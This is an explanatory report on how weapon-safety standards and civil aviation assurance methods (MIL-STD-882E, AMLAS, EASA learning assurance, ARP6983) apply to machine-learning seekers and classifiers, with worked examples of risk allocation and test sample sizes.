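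A hypothetical missile locks on after launch and has no radio link. The hazard is that its seeker classifies a bus as a military truck and steers the missile into it. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic. Nothing can stop the missile once it has locked on, so the software belongs in category 1. Together, these ratings give an index of 1, which requires the developer to analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. If the developer leaves any of this unfinished, the program manager must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager can then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the High risk. Acceptance also requires the agreement of a representative of the future users. The standard therefore permits a learned seeker with unfinished analysis or testing if someone formally accepts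 the risk.

The safety standard and Directive 3000.09 define "autonomous" differently. Under the directive, this missile could count as semi-autonomous because an operator chose its target. The standard's classification depends only on whether anything can correct the software's mistake.

Adding a radio link and an abort button might move the seeker into category 2, but the index for a catastrophic hazard would still be 1. The developer would have to reach category 3 to get an index of 2 and be excused from the code analysis. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) identifies category 3 as the safest one available to software that controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information. The paper also observes that learned software has particular trouble reaching category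 3 because it is often the only part of a system that examines the data and decides what to do about it, which is the case in a seeker.

### Why software gets tasks instead of a failure rate

The Department of Defense explains in the standard that the failure probability of a single software function is very difficult to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by operating many identical valves until some wear out, but software doesn't wear out. An error in the code produces the same wrong result in every copy of the weapon whenever the triggering input occurs, and it may stay hidden for years if that input is rare. Each program is also largely unique, so engineers can learn little about one missile's software from the record of another's. The level-of-rigor tasks substitute for a failure probability by giving reviewers grounds for confidence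 that few errors remain, though they don't measure how many.

Guidance written by software-safety officials from across the armed forces takes this further. In *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks* (2018), the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities advise engineers to set the software's failure probability to 1 in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of failures. Imagine that a motor ignites by accident only if the software sends a false command and a separate hardware switch also fails, which happens once in 1,000 such cases. If the engineers guessed that the software errs once in 1,000 cases too, they would arrive at a reassuring one in a million:

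1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Setting the software's probability to 1 gives a result of one in 1,000. Because this is the worst case for the software, the result shows how much protection the rest of the design provides.

Learned components complicate the argument because engineers can measure how often they are wrong. A developer can show a network thousands of labeled images and count the errors, and that count is often the best evidence available. But the resulting error rate is a poor figure to put into a fault tree, because it holds only for scenes like those in the sample and errors on successive frames are not independent. A seeker that misidentifies a bus in one frame will probably misidentify it in the next, since the two frames are nearly identical. Setting the probability of error to 1 is still a sensible way to find out what would stop the missile if the network were wrong.

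### The numerical limit on fuzes

The US standard MIL-STD-1316 and its NATO counterpart, STANAG 4187, require that the probability of a fuze arming or firing before the intentional start of its arming sequence not exceed one in a million. Looser limits apply from that point until the munition reaches a safe distance from the people who launched it.

Both standards favor simple mechanisms. A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming by itself and each released by a different physical condition. The designer might use the acceleration of launch for one and the airflow of flight for the other, so that no single accident, such as dropping the weapon, reproduces both. If each feature fails in one accident out of 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident out of a million. If a shared cause such as corrosion also disables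 both features in one accident out of 100,000, the combined rate rises to about 11 in a million, and improving either feature separately would hardly change it.

The standards make it hard to use a neural network as one of these safety features. Engineers can list the states of a mechanical lock, test its parts and explain why it cannot open early, but they can't do this for a network with millions of weights. Showing a one-in-a-million failure rate by trial alone would take millions of trials. Using two networks would not solve the problem, since networks trained on similar data tend to fail on the same unfamiliar inputs.

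Fuze safety does not compensate for a bad seeker either. Fuze safety features mainly protect the people who store, carry and launch the weapon. They no longer prevent detonation once the missile nears its target, so a fuze that meets every requirement will still detonate if the seeker guides the missile to the wrong target, such as a bus. The strictest numerical safety limit in the weapon therefore applies to the fuze, which does not need learned software, while the seeker, where developers most want to use such software, has no equivalent limit. Designers can borrow from fuzes the principle of surrounding a doubtful part with simple, independent barriers, which category 3 also requires.

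### Which tasks still work on a trained network

In their slides *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Navy safety engineers Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) list as one of the open questions what it means to analyze the architecture, design or code of a neural network when even its developer has a limited understanding of how it works. The answer differs from task to task.

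Requirements analysis works well for learned components and becomes more important. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities identify ambiguous, incorrect or missing requirements as the primary cause of software defects. In a learned component, the labels on the training images also act as unofficial requirements. If one team of labelers marks armed pickup trucks as military vehicles and another marks them as civilian, the network is trained on a contradiction that appears in no written specification. Reviewers can still trace each requirement to the hazard it addresses, but not to the lines of code that implement it.

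Architecture analysis also still works, as long as "architecture" means the arrangement of the whole weapon. Engineers can trace what the seeker's output can trigger, which other parts depend on it, and whether anything independent could stop a wrong classification from leading to an attack. They can separate safety-critical functions from the rest and examine the connections between them. They can do all this without understanding the network's weights. Machine-learning engineers also use "architecture" for the arrangement of layers inside a network, but studying those layers reveals very little about how the network will classify buses and trucks.

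Design analysis is only partly useful for a trained network. Experienced reviewers will catch an unsuitable type of network, too little training data, or a poor balance between the two kinds of recognition error during training. At the highest level of rigor, however, the joint guidance also requires engineers to verify that every variable and functional statement in a safety-critical module has a predefined behavior, which the weights in a trained network do not have.

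Code analysis suffers the most. The joint guidance reserves five tasks for the highest level of rigor, and all of them depend on reading or running code. Besides the check on variables and statements, engineers must trace each safety function through the program to make sure that every path ends as intended, walk through the critical code in detail, inspect it for possible faults, and achieve modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding form of test coverage. This requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program switches the seeker on only if the missile is inside its area, has time left and has received no abort order. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough, one with all three conditions met and one for each condition failing alone.

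This method depends on decisions that a programmer wrote down. Nagy and colleagues conclude that a team probably could not complete all the tasks for a learned function that could have catastrophic consequences. A less scrupulous team could easily complete the coverage task, which may be worse. The code around a network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so a handful of images might run every line and branch, giving a perfect coverage score without showing anything about how the network classifies buses.

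The surrounding code is still worth reviewing carefully, because ordinary inspection can find errors that could ruin a good network, such as scaling pixel brightness incorrectly or corrupting the stored weights. The review establishes that the computer runs the network correctly, but not whether the network's outputs are correct.

Verification therefore has to rely mostly on testing, although testing a network is less conclusive than testing hand-written code. When testers check hand-written code just inside and just outside a boundary, they can assume that points farther away will behave the same way because the code gives them grounds to do so. They have no such grounds for assuming that a network will treat one image as it treated another. Testing every input is infeasible, since even a grayscale image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible versions.

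Some of the existing test tasks still suit neural networks well. Developers must repeat all the tests for any safety function they update, which is also what they should do after retraining a network. At the two highest levels of rigor, they must validate simulations against real hardware and data. Simulated images used for training should be validated just as strictly.

To report honestly, the developer of the invented missile would have to mark the code analysis as incomplete, so the software's contribution to risk would be High however well the seeker performed in trials. The developer can seek acceptance of that risk, add independent safeguards until the seeker qualifies for category 3, or persuade the customer to accept different tasks.

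### Proposals from the Navy, the Army and aviation

The 2021 Navy paper explores the last two of these options. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which oversees the safety of the Navy's weapons, funded the research. Nagy and colleagues tried their ideas on a fictional pair of delivery robots carrying hazardous packages. Each robot follows satellite navigation most of the way, then switches to a neural network that recognizes the recipient from camera and infrared images. Delivering to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The developers have few real images and train the network mostly on synthetic ones. The case therefore shares much of the safety problem of a learned seeker.

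The paper finds that the early steps of hazard analysis need no change, because the severity of a mishap and the software's degree of control do not depend on how developers produced the software. Problems begin with the level-of-rigor tasks. The paper proposes that a function needs special treatment if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample smaller than the full range of cases it will encounter. Nearly every trained network meets the second criterion. A practical advantage of this test is that engineers do not have to agree on what counts as AI.

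Before going further, developers of a function that qualifies would have to explain why ordinary code could not do the job and why no person or conventional device could check the result. They would also have to document where the training data came from, whether outsiders will review it, and how corrupted inputs would affect the network. The order of these questions shows the paper's preference for keeping machine learning out of critical functions where possible and adding checks where it must be used.

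That advice is sound for the robots but harder to follow in a missile whose seeker uses AI because ordinary code recognizes vehicles badly. The paper also sets no pass mark for its questions, so a reviewer has no threshold for rejecting a developer's explanation of why synthetic images represent the real world.

The ideas spread but did not become part of the governing standard, so they were not binding. By 2022 Nagy had developed them into 14 level-of-rigor tasks for AI. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes the tasks as covering five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. The more confidence a program needs in a function, the more of the tasks it performs. By October 2024 similar material had reached the Pentagon's training for safety engineers. *Workforce Development*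 (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) outlines an online course at the Defense Acquisition University with lessons on a criticality index for machine learning and on recognizing evidence that developers have completed AI level-of-rigor tasks.

An office in the Army's Aviation and Missile Command approached the problem through risk assessment. Its presentation, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), hosted by the Pentagon information service DSIAC, separates logic-based systems, which draw conclusions from rules that people wrote, from machine learning, deep learning and statistical methods. The distinction is useful because sales material may describe both groups as AI, but a reviewer can understand a written rule by reading it and cannot do the same with a model's weights.

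They also grade software on a scale from 1A to 3B. The labels match those of the European civil aviation regulator, whose scale runs from software that assists a person to software whose decisions nobody can override. The Army expected to see releases up to 3A, where, on the European scale, a person can still override the software. Nobody could override a missile with no radio link after launch, so it would be beyond 3A. The scale measures human involvement more finely than the five control categories, but it gives reviewers no method for examining a network. One command adapted its own process this way, and the Pentagon-wide standard did not change as a result.

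A third approach comes from aviation, where engineers use the term "complex functions" for functions, including learned ones, that conventional methods cannot fully assure. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice under which developers leave the complex function largely unproven and put their effort into simpler software that keeps the aircraft within safe bounds. This shifts the safety standard's demanding tasks from the complex function, which reviewers cannot assess, to the simpler software, which they can.

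The practice is voluntary and comes from civil aviation, so it applies to a military aircraft only if the responsible airworthiness authority accepts it. The Pentagon's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, dates from 2014 and predates the practice. Airworthiness also has a narrower purpose than weapon safety. It protects people from an aircraft that crashes or breaks up, but an airworthy attack drone can still fly into the wrong vehicle.

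### The unfinished revision of the standard

The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. According to its cover letter, which Green quotes, the existing guidance on machine learning and AI was "woefully lacking" and software safety could no longer assume deterministic software. The criticism of the guidance was fair, but the point about determinism was slightly off for most weapons. A seeker with frozen weights is ordinarily as deterministic as any other program, but reviewers lack a way to work out its behavior from its weights. The draft brought machine learning into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. The two elements that would have mattered most, a matrix of AI categories and an AI criticality index to replace the software one, were unfinished.

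In February 2021 the Pentagon's standardization officials decided to set up a joint working group. Federal agencies must use industry standards where practical, so the group first had to consider whether one could replace the military standard. Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, an SAE International standard called GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and its wording would not bind a contractor. The officials overseeing the group then told it to canvass standards bodies again and to list the military standard's weaknesses.

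That list had 62 entries by October 2024, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). They said the Air Force would prepare 882F if the working group recommended a revision and the Pentagon's standardization council approved it, and that 882G would follow. Nearly four years after the first draft, the Pentagon had not yet formally decided to revise the standard.

No successor to MIL-STD-882E has appeared publicly as of early December 2026. In June, a standards catalog still listed the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current version. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement issued in May, still cites 882E. The additions Hales lists for Change 1 concern civilian harm, and none covers AI. In its formal text, the Pentagon therefore still applies the tasks it devised for hand-written code to seekers that use machine learning.

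Programs may use their own versions of the software matrices without waiting for a new edition, provided their military service formally approves them. The joint guidance also allows a customer and developer to agree on a tailored list of tasks. A missile program could use this freedom to require an independent review of the training data or a full retest after every retraining, but it could also drop the code analysis without replacing it. The guidance recommends adjusting which tasks apply at each level and rewriting tasks only as a last resort, but some rewriting is unavoidable for a learned component. The quality of the result depends on whether the people drafting the contract know what to require.

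## Specifying a learned component and its data

A contract for a learned seeker must state how often the network may be wrong and in what conditions, and what data the developer has to train it on. Safety engineers derive these requirements from a rule for the whole weapon.

### From a safety rule to an error rate

In an invented example, a base defends itself against drones with interceptors whose seekers use a learned classifier. The safety rule is that an interceptor must not home on a crewed aircraft more than once in a million launches. This does not translate directly into a limit on the classifier, because a wrong classification is only part of the accident. A crewed aircraft has to be in view, the classifier has to mistake it for a drone, and any safeguard has to fail to stop the interceptor. The probability of the accident in one launch is therefore a product:

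P(aircraft in view) × P(classifier errs, given an aircraft in view) × P(safeguard fails, given that the classifier erred)

Suppose a crewed aircraft is in view in 1 percent of launches and an independent safeguard fails 1 percent of the time. If p is the classifier's error rate in those encounters, then

0.01 × p × 0.01 ≤ 0.000001, so p ≤ 0.01

The classifier may err in at most 1 percent of encounters with crewed aircraft. If the engineers assume that the safeguard always fails, the limit drops to 0.01 percent, which would take about 100 times as many trials to demonstrate.

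Engineers call this step allocating the risk. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, a method from the University of York, advise setting less strict safety requirements for a learned component where conventional parts provide a backup. They also count people as possible backups, as long as the engineers allow for people's tendency to trust machines too much. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, allocate risk in a similar way for an aircraft that uses a camera to help it land. In their illustrative table, the system may fail to detect the runway once in 10,000 approaches but may report a wrong pitch angle only once in a billion. The looser limit is reasonable for the network that detects runways because it does not operate the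 controls, and conventional software bounds and monitors its output.

The safeguard justifies its credit only if it fails independently of the classifier. If the interceptor's safeguard were a second program that checks the object's shape in the same infrared image, it might fail on 1 percent of all images, but mostly on hazy ones, which also confuse the classifier. If it failed in half the cases where the classifier had already erred, the last term in the product would be 0.5, and the classifier's limit would be 0.02 percent, only twice the limit with no safeguard. A receiver that picks up aircraft identification signals would justify more credit because haze does not affect it, although it would miss an aircraft whose transmitter was off.

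The permitted error rate also depends on where the interceptors are based. If commanders move them beside a busy airport, where a crewed aircraft is in view in 10 percent of launches, the permitted rate drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, even though the software is unchanged.

Hawkins and colleagues treat the limit of one in a million as an input, which engineers can take from an existing system's record, a standard, or experts and users. The arithmetic therefore cannot show whether that limit is right. Directive 3000.09 sets no such limit for US weapons, so a program has to choose one before anyone can calculate what the classifier must achieve.

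### Stating the operating conditions

An error rate means little without the conditions in which it applies. The *Concept Paper*, guidance published in March 2024 by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation, describes these conditions at two levels. The "operational domain" is the set of conditions in which the whole system must work, and the "operational design domain" describes the learned component's conditions in more detail. For the interceptor, the operational domain might include distance from the base, time of day and visibility. The classifier's operational design domain would add properties of the image, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration.

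The component can be specified for a narrower range of conditions than the system. A classifier might be specified only for clear weather, for example, so the crew would need another way to identify targets in fog. The limits can also depend on each other. Another classifier might have to work at eight kilometers in clear air but only at three in haze.

*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, a paper from Airbus's defense division by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, gives an example of such a list for a hypothetical network that finds a receiving aircraft in images from a refueling tanker's cameras. The network must recognize F-15s and F-16s in clear and cloudy skies while the tanker flies over sea and desert. Other requirements limit the receiving aircraft's roll angle. The network might also work over forest, but the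 developers would not have claimed that it does.

Writing the list is hard because the designer has to foresee which properties of a scene affect the network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a procedure for it. According to the paper, EASA makes these definitions central to its approach but gives developers no further guidance on how to write them.

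### Performance and robustness

Hawkins and colleagues say every learned component must have two kinds of safety requirement. Performance requirements set measurable limits on its errors. Robustness requirements cover inputs that resemble the training data but differ from it because of changes in the surroundings or a fault such as a failing sensor.

For the interceptor, the main performance requirement would be that the classifier marks a crewed aircraft as a drone in no more than 1 percent of encounters. A companion requirement might be that it recognizes at least 95 percent of attacking drones. Both requirements need a unit, and counting errors per encounter is less ambiguous than counting them per image. If the seeker takes 300 images during a flight, an error rate of 1 percent per image typically allows three misclassified images, and their effect depends on how the software combines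 its scores into a decision.

An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Let gliders make up 2 percent of encounters with crewed aircraft, and let the classifier mistake 30 percent of them for drones. If it errs on only 0.4 percent of everything else, its overall error rate is

0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.004 ≈ 0.0099

This just meets the 1 percent limit, although nearly one glider in three would depend entirely on the safeguard. The specification therefore needs separate limits for the aircraft types and conditions that matter. Some errors are also more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 70, which is much more dangerous than reading it as 30.

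Robustness requirements are easily left too vague to test. In the refueling example, the network must "be robust to the presence of different cloud types in the background", which a tester cannot check without knowing which cloud types are covered and how far performance may fall. Hawkins and colleagues suggest listing the ways inputs can vary, such as differences among the objects, weather, and known sensor faults. For the interceptor, a usable requirement might apply the same 1 percent limit to helicopters seen from any angle with up to a third of the image obscured.

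Even a carefully worded requirement leaves out some of what people mean. If an officer orders a gunner not to fire at crewed aircraft, the gunner will probably realize that a hot-air balloon counts. A classifier trained without examples of balloons has no such understanding. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between the intention and the written requirement a "semantic gap", and they expect it to grow as engineers transfer judgments from people to machines. A gunner can also decide on the spot how much doubt is too much, but for a learned classifier, someone has to set that limit as a number during design.

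### Data as part of the specification

Civil aviation has the same difficulty as weapon safety, because DO-178C, its main standard for airborne software, also requires developers to trace requirements to code. Durand and colleagues point out that a network's parameters come from its training data, so tracing a parameter to a requirement means connecting the data to the requirements.

The training data are therefore part of the specification. If the written requirements cover gliders but the training images include none, the developers have in effect dropped that requirement, and a reviewer who reads only the documents will not notice. Hawkins and colleagues observe that machine-learning developers often like to leave requirements implicit in the data to avoid writing precise ones. This works poorly for safety because accidents tend to involve rare situations that a loosely collected data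 set may not contain.

In the refueling example, de Cacqueray and colleagues start with the system requirement to operate in clear and cloudy skies. They refine it into four lighting conditions for the network: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. They then require each condition to make up 25 percent of the images in most of the data sets, and each image to have its lighting recorded. A reviewer can trace the requirements from the aircraft's mission to a count of image files.

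The chain also exposes a weakness in how the developers are to classify each image's lighting. They are to use average brightness, which may not distinguish a cloudy morning over pale desert from a sunny one over dark water, and is a poor guide to whether the time is morning or afternoon. Even with perfect records, the chain covers only the steps before training. A reviewer can confirm that a quarter of the images show cloudy mornings, but needs the network's results on separate test images to establish that it performs well in those conditions.

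AMLAS groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the interceptor, relevant images would come from its own type of sensor looking up at aircraft, not from a satellite. Completeness requires examples across the operating conditions. Accuracy largely concerns the labels, including how people agree on them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye-disease images in which the same model made 30 percent fewer errors after its developers replaced labels chosen by a majority vote of three specialists with labels the specialists had agreed on through discussion.

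Balance concerns how many examples of each kind the data contain. A DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney injury was trained on data that were 93.6 percent male, which put its performance on women in doubt despite impressive overall results. But balanced data are usually not typical of service. The refueling example requires equal shares of each lighting condition, which real missions will not have. For the interceptor, developers would want far more images of drones and gliders than a camera at the base would record in an ordinary week. That is sensible for training, but the average error rate on such a set does not estimate the rate in service unless the results are weighted by how often each case occurs there.

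### Complete data about an unknown enemy

To measure completeness, EASA suggests that developers divide the range of each operating condition into intervals, treat each combination of intervals as a cell, and count the images in each cell. An empty cell is a missing case. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of conditions. Six conditions with five intervals each give 15,625 cells, and ten give almost 10 million. EASA accepts in its guidance that most assessments will need expert judgment and that nobody can list every possible background.

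EASA considers data representative if they are sampled independently from the right distribution. Developers of a landing aid can find that distribution in weather and traffic records. Weapon developers can do the same only for the parts of a scene that the enemy does not control.

For the interceptor, this division partly favors safety. The 1 percent limit concerns crewed aircraft, most of which are airliners, helicopters and friendly military planes. Developers can photograph these aircraft and use air-traffic records to find how often each type passes the base, so they can make a reasonable case that the data for this requirement are complete and representative, even if they know very little about the enemy.

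The requirement to recognize 95 percent of attacking drones is different because the enemy hides its equipment, modifies it, and chooses which types to send. Completeness can then only mean coverage of a dated list, such as every drone type that intelligence agencies had identified by a certain month, and that list includes only what the defender knows about. "Representative" has no stable meaning, because the enemy may change the mix of drones in response to how well the interceptor deals with each type. A better requirement would set a minimum performance for every type on the list, which does not depend on the mix, and state what the interceptor must do with an object that matches none of them.

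The two requirements are still connected, because retraining the classifier to detect a new enemy drone may cause it to mistake more light aircraft for drones. After retraining on new data about the enemy, the classifier should therefore be checked against the safety limit again, even if civilian traffic has not changed.

EASA expects developers to know where their data came from, but an intelligence agency may refuse to reveal how it obtained a picture. EASA's guidance partly addresses this problem for data from outside suppliers. A developer may treat a later point in the data's history as the origin if the developer explains how the supplier handled the data before then. For a weapon, a reviewer with the right clearance could check the earlier steps and certify them to the developer.

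Simulated images can fill some gaps. EASA prefers real-world test data, supplemented by synthetic data for cases that are too dangerous or rare to record. Hawkins and colleagues warn that the simulator may need its own approval. De Cacqueray and colleagues found that existing real images would not cover the conditions of their refueling example, in which two well-known American fighters fly close to a friendly tanker's cameras. A developer who needs images of an enemy's newest drone will probably depend much more on simulation, and will have less real footage to check it against.

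### AMLAS and the safety case

AMLAS organizes this work into six stages, which run alongside the development of the network:

1. Scoping. Engineers describe the weapon, its surroundings and the component, and allocate safety requirements to the component. The interceptor's classifier gets its limit of 1 percent of encounters here.
2. Safety requirements. They translate the allocated requirements into performance and robustness requirements for the network, and experts or simulations check that a network meeting them would make the weapon safe.
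3. Data management. They write the data requirements, justify them, collect and label the data, and check the result. They keep a log of compromises, such as images from a slightly different camera.
4. Model learning. Developers train the network and test it internally.
5. Model verification. The network faces data that played no part in its development, and engineers compare the results with the safety requirements.
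6. Deployment. Engineers install the network on the weapon's computer and test it with the rest of the system.

The stages are iterative. If verification shows that the classifier confuses gliders with drones, the team may have to collect more images of gliders, retrain the network, or reconsider the requirement.

Engineers finish each stage by filling in a template for part of an argument. Together the parts form a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The top claim in the interceptor's case would be that the classifier meets its allocated safety requirements at the bases where crews will use it. One branch below it would support the claim that the network meets those requirements, and another the claim that it still meets them once installed on the weapon. The lowest claims would rest on evidence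 such as test results or a report on how the team labeled its images. Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram so that reviewers can see which evidence supports which claim.

A safety case gives a skeptical reviewer specific claims to challenge. If the argument relies on two years of recordings from one base, the reviewer can ask why those recordings should represent conditions at another base. A test report alone would not reveal that assumption. But the developer usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so a neat diagram does not prove that the argument is sound.

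AMLAS also has a narrow scope. It applies mainly to networks that learn from labeled data and stop learning before use. It assumes that the requirements allocated to the component are correct, which the safety case for the whole system has to justify. If the interceptor's engineers had wrongly treated a safeguard that uses the same sensor as independent of the classifier, the weapon would be too dangerous even if the classifier's safety case were flawless.

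### The W-shaped process

While AMLAS concentrates on the argument, a related method from civil aviation deals with the order of the engineering work. EASA developed it with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight software, in a project that ran from July 2019 to March 2020. They added a second V, for learning, to the V-model of requirements and matching tests.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on a follow-up project, describes the steps. Engineers begin with the requirements for the component and then create the data sets. Before training, they choose the candidate network designs, the measures of success, and the hardware and software for training. They then train and compare networks, pick one, and complete the first V by evaluating it on test data, including how it fails.

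In the second V, engineers move the trained network onto the onboard computer and verify it again, because developers often compress a network or round its weights to fit a small processor, which can alter its outputs. A missile's computer has tight limits on size and power, so an error rate that developers measured on a workstation does not automatically apply to the weapon. Engineers also check speed and memory use, as they would for any software. Finally, they verify independently that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data matched the requirements, before returning to the requirements of the whole system.

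EASA calls the evidence from this process "learning assurance". One of its objectives shows how far current theory lags behind what regulators would like. Developers should provide a mathematical limit on the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error in use. A classic formula that EASA cites gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples and d measures the complexity of the family of models that training selects from. If d and N are both one million and δ is 5 percent, the limit is about 0.83. A network with no errors in training could be wrong about 83 percent of the time in use without contradicting the formula. Reducing the limit to 1 percentage point would take more than 100 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks and suggests that developers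 can get tighter ones from test results.

### The unfinished civil standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been turning these ideas into a standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in October 2026, when EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed a publication target of December 31, 2026. Earlier targets were the end of 2025, given on the same page, and June 2026, given when the committee briefed the US aviation regulator in August 2025. The slides from that briefing, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, which helps explain the delay.

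The draft follows the W-shaped process. It introduces the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need. Engineers assess the constituent as a single unit, while existing aviation standards still govern the system around it. In the refueling example, the unit includes the software that shrinks the camera image, the network, and the software that converts the network's output back to the original image's coordinates. This boundary is sensible because a scaling error before or after the network could make the final coordinates wrong.

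The first edition covers only networks that learn from labeled data and no longer change once in use. It leaves out cybersecurity and human factors. It also limits how critical a network's function can be. Aviation assigns each function a development assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. Developers may not use the new standard for anything above level C. The refueling network is at level D. On the same scale, a seeker that could steer a missile into a bus would be at level A, so the standard would not cover it. Engineers might bring the seeker down to level C or below by adding independent safeguards, through the same kind of allocation as in the interceptor example.

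The ceiling shows that, after seven years of work, the committee of manufacturers, regulators and academics is not prepared to offer a process for learned software whose failure could kill many people.

EASA is also still developing its rules. In November 2025, it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. The 2024 guidance does not accept systems that continue to learn in use. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which also covers reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and reward, and systems that operate with no person present,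 the closest civil equivalent to a missile that nobody can recall.

### How far civil methods carry over to weapons

These civil documents do not bind weapons developers. EASA has no authority over military aircraft, which each European country regulates itself, and de Cacqueray and colleagues expect that armed forces will need additional standards for ethics, critical missions and robustness in combat. A customer can still require civil methods in a contract, and much of their content would work unchanged, because allocating risk, stating operating conditions and connecting requirements to data do not depend on the system's purpose.

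Requirements are harder to write for a weapon than for a civil aircraft. Harm to people is always a failure in civil aviation, but a weapon's specification has to distinguish the harm that commanders intend from the harm they do not, and a sensor may be unable to detect the difference. "Do not home on a crewed aircraft" is a fairly good requirement because people can usually label crewed aircraft correctly in images. "Do not home on a civilian truck" is much worse because an army may use the same model of truck, and a network cannot learn from labeled images to tell who owns it. Engineers can specify the visible categories, but a commander has to decide which of them the weapon may attack at a given place and time.

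Civil systems also often have a safe fallback, such as handing control back to a pilot, but an interceptor that breaks off because its classifier is uncertain may let the drone reach the base. AMLAS calls for a balance between safety and usefulness, but it was not written for systems in which attacking the wrong target and failing to attack the right one can both kill people.

The most serious problem is that an opponent can adapt to the software, while civil methods assume that conditions such as fog and glare do not. Durand and colleagues consider inputs deliberately altered to fool a network, and reasonably judge them unlikely to affect how a camera sees an airport. A weapon developer can't make that assumption. An annex to the European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper identifies military systems as a setting where such manipulation would be especially dangerous. Yet cybersecurity is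 outside the scope of the first edition of ARP6983/ED-324.

An opponent can undermine some parts of a civil-style argument for the interceptor more easily than others. How often crewed aircraft appear depends mostly on civilian and friendly traffic, although fighting can close an airport or cause a surge in evacuation flights. The classifier's error rate holds only while scenes resemble the test data. The safeguard's failure rate may rise if jamming affects its receiver. If jamming also degrades the classifier's other inputs, the two may start to fail together, and the multiplication that justified the 1 percent limit is no longer valid. Engineers who use the civil approach for a weapon should therefore date each figure, record the enemy actions assumed in estimating it, and recalculate the limit when the figure or those assumptions change.

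## Testing, simulation and the number of trials

The interceptor's classifier must not mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone in more than 1 percent of encounters, a limit engineers derived from the rule for the whole weapon. Testers check such a limit by running the classifier on encounters and counting its mistakes. Smaller limits require more encounters, and the rarest accidents would require more than anyone can test.

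### From a limit to a number of trials

Let p be the limit, and suppose that the encounters are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in the next no more likely. A classifier with an error rate of exactly p gets one encounter right with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It could therefore pass a short test by luck. To have confidence C in the result, testers make the test long enough that such a classifier would pass with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

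(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95 percent confidence, n is close to 3 divided by p. The table applies the rule to the limits in the interceptor example.

| Limit | Trials without failure, 95 percent confidence | Case in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 encounters | Independent safeguard |
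| 0.1% | 2,995 encounters | The same, beside a busy airport |
| 0.02% | 14,978 encounters | Safeguard that shares the classifier's sensor |
| 0.01% | 29,956 encounters | No credit for a safeguard |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 launches | Whole weapon, tested only by firing it |

The 95 percent describes the test, not the classifier, and means that a classifier whose true error rate is at or above the limit would fail at least 95 times in 100. A classifier that is within the limit can also fail. With a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, it would get through 299 encounters without a mistake only 22 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent, that rises to 74 percent, so developers have to aim well below the limit. Testers can decide beforehand to allow one mistake, but they then need 473 encounters.

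It is feasible to collect 299 encounters, because nobody has to fire anything. Testers can point the seeker at passing aircraft from the ground or carry it under another aircraft. The difficulty is in making the encounters independent. Suppose the testers use 13 flights, with 23 passes on each in the same weather and against the same aircraft. That makes 299 passes, but if the results within a flight have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction gives

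299 / (1 + 22 × 0.5) ≈ 25

A clean record over 25 independent encounters supports a limit of about 11 percent, not 1 percent.

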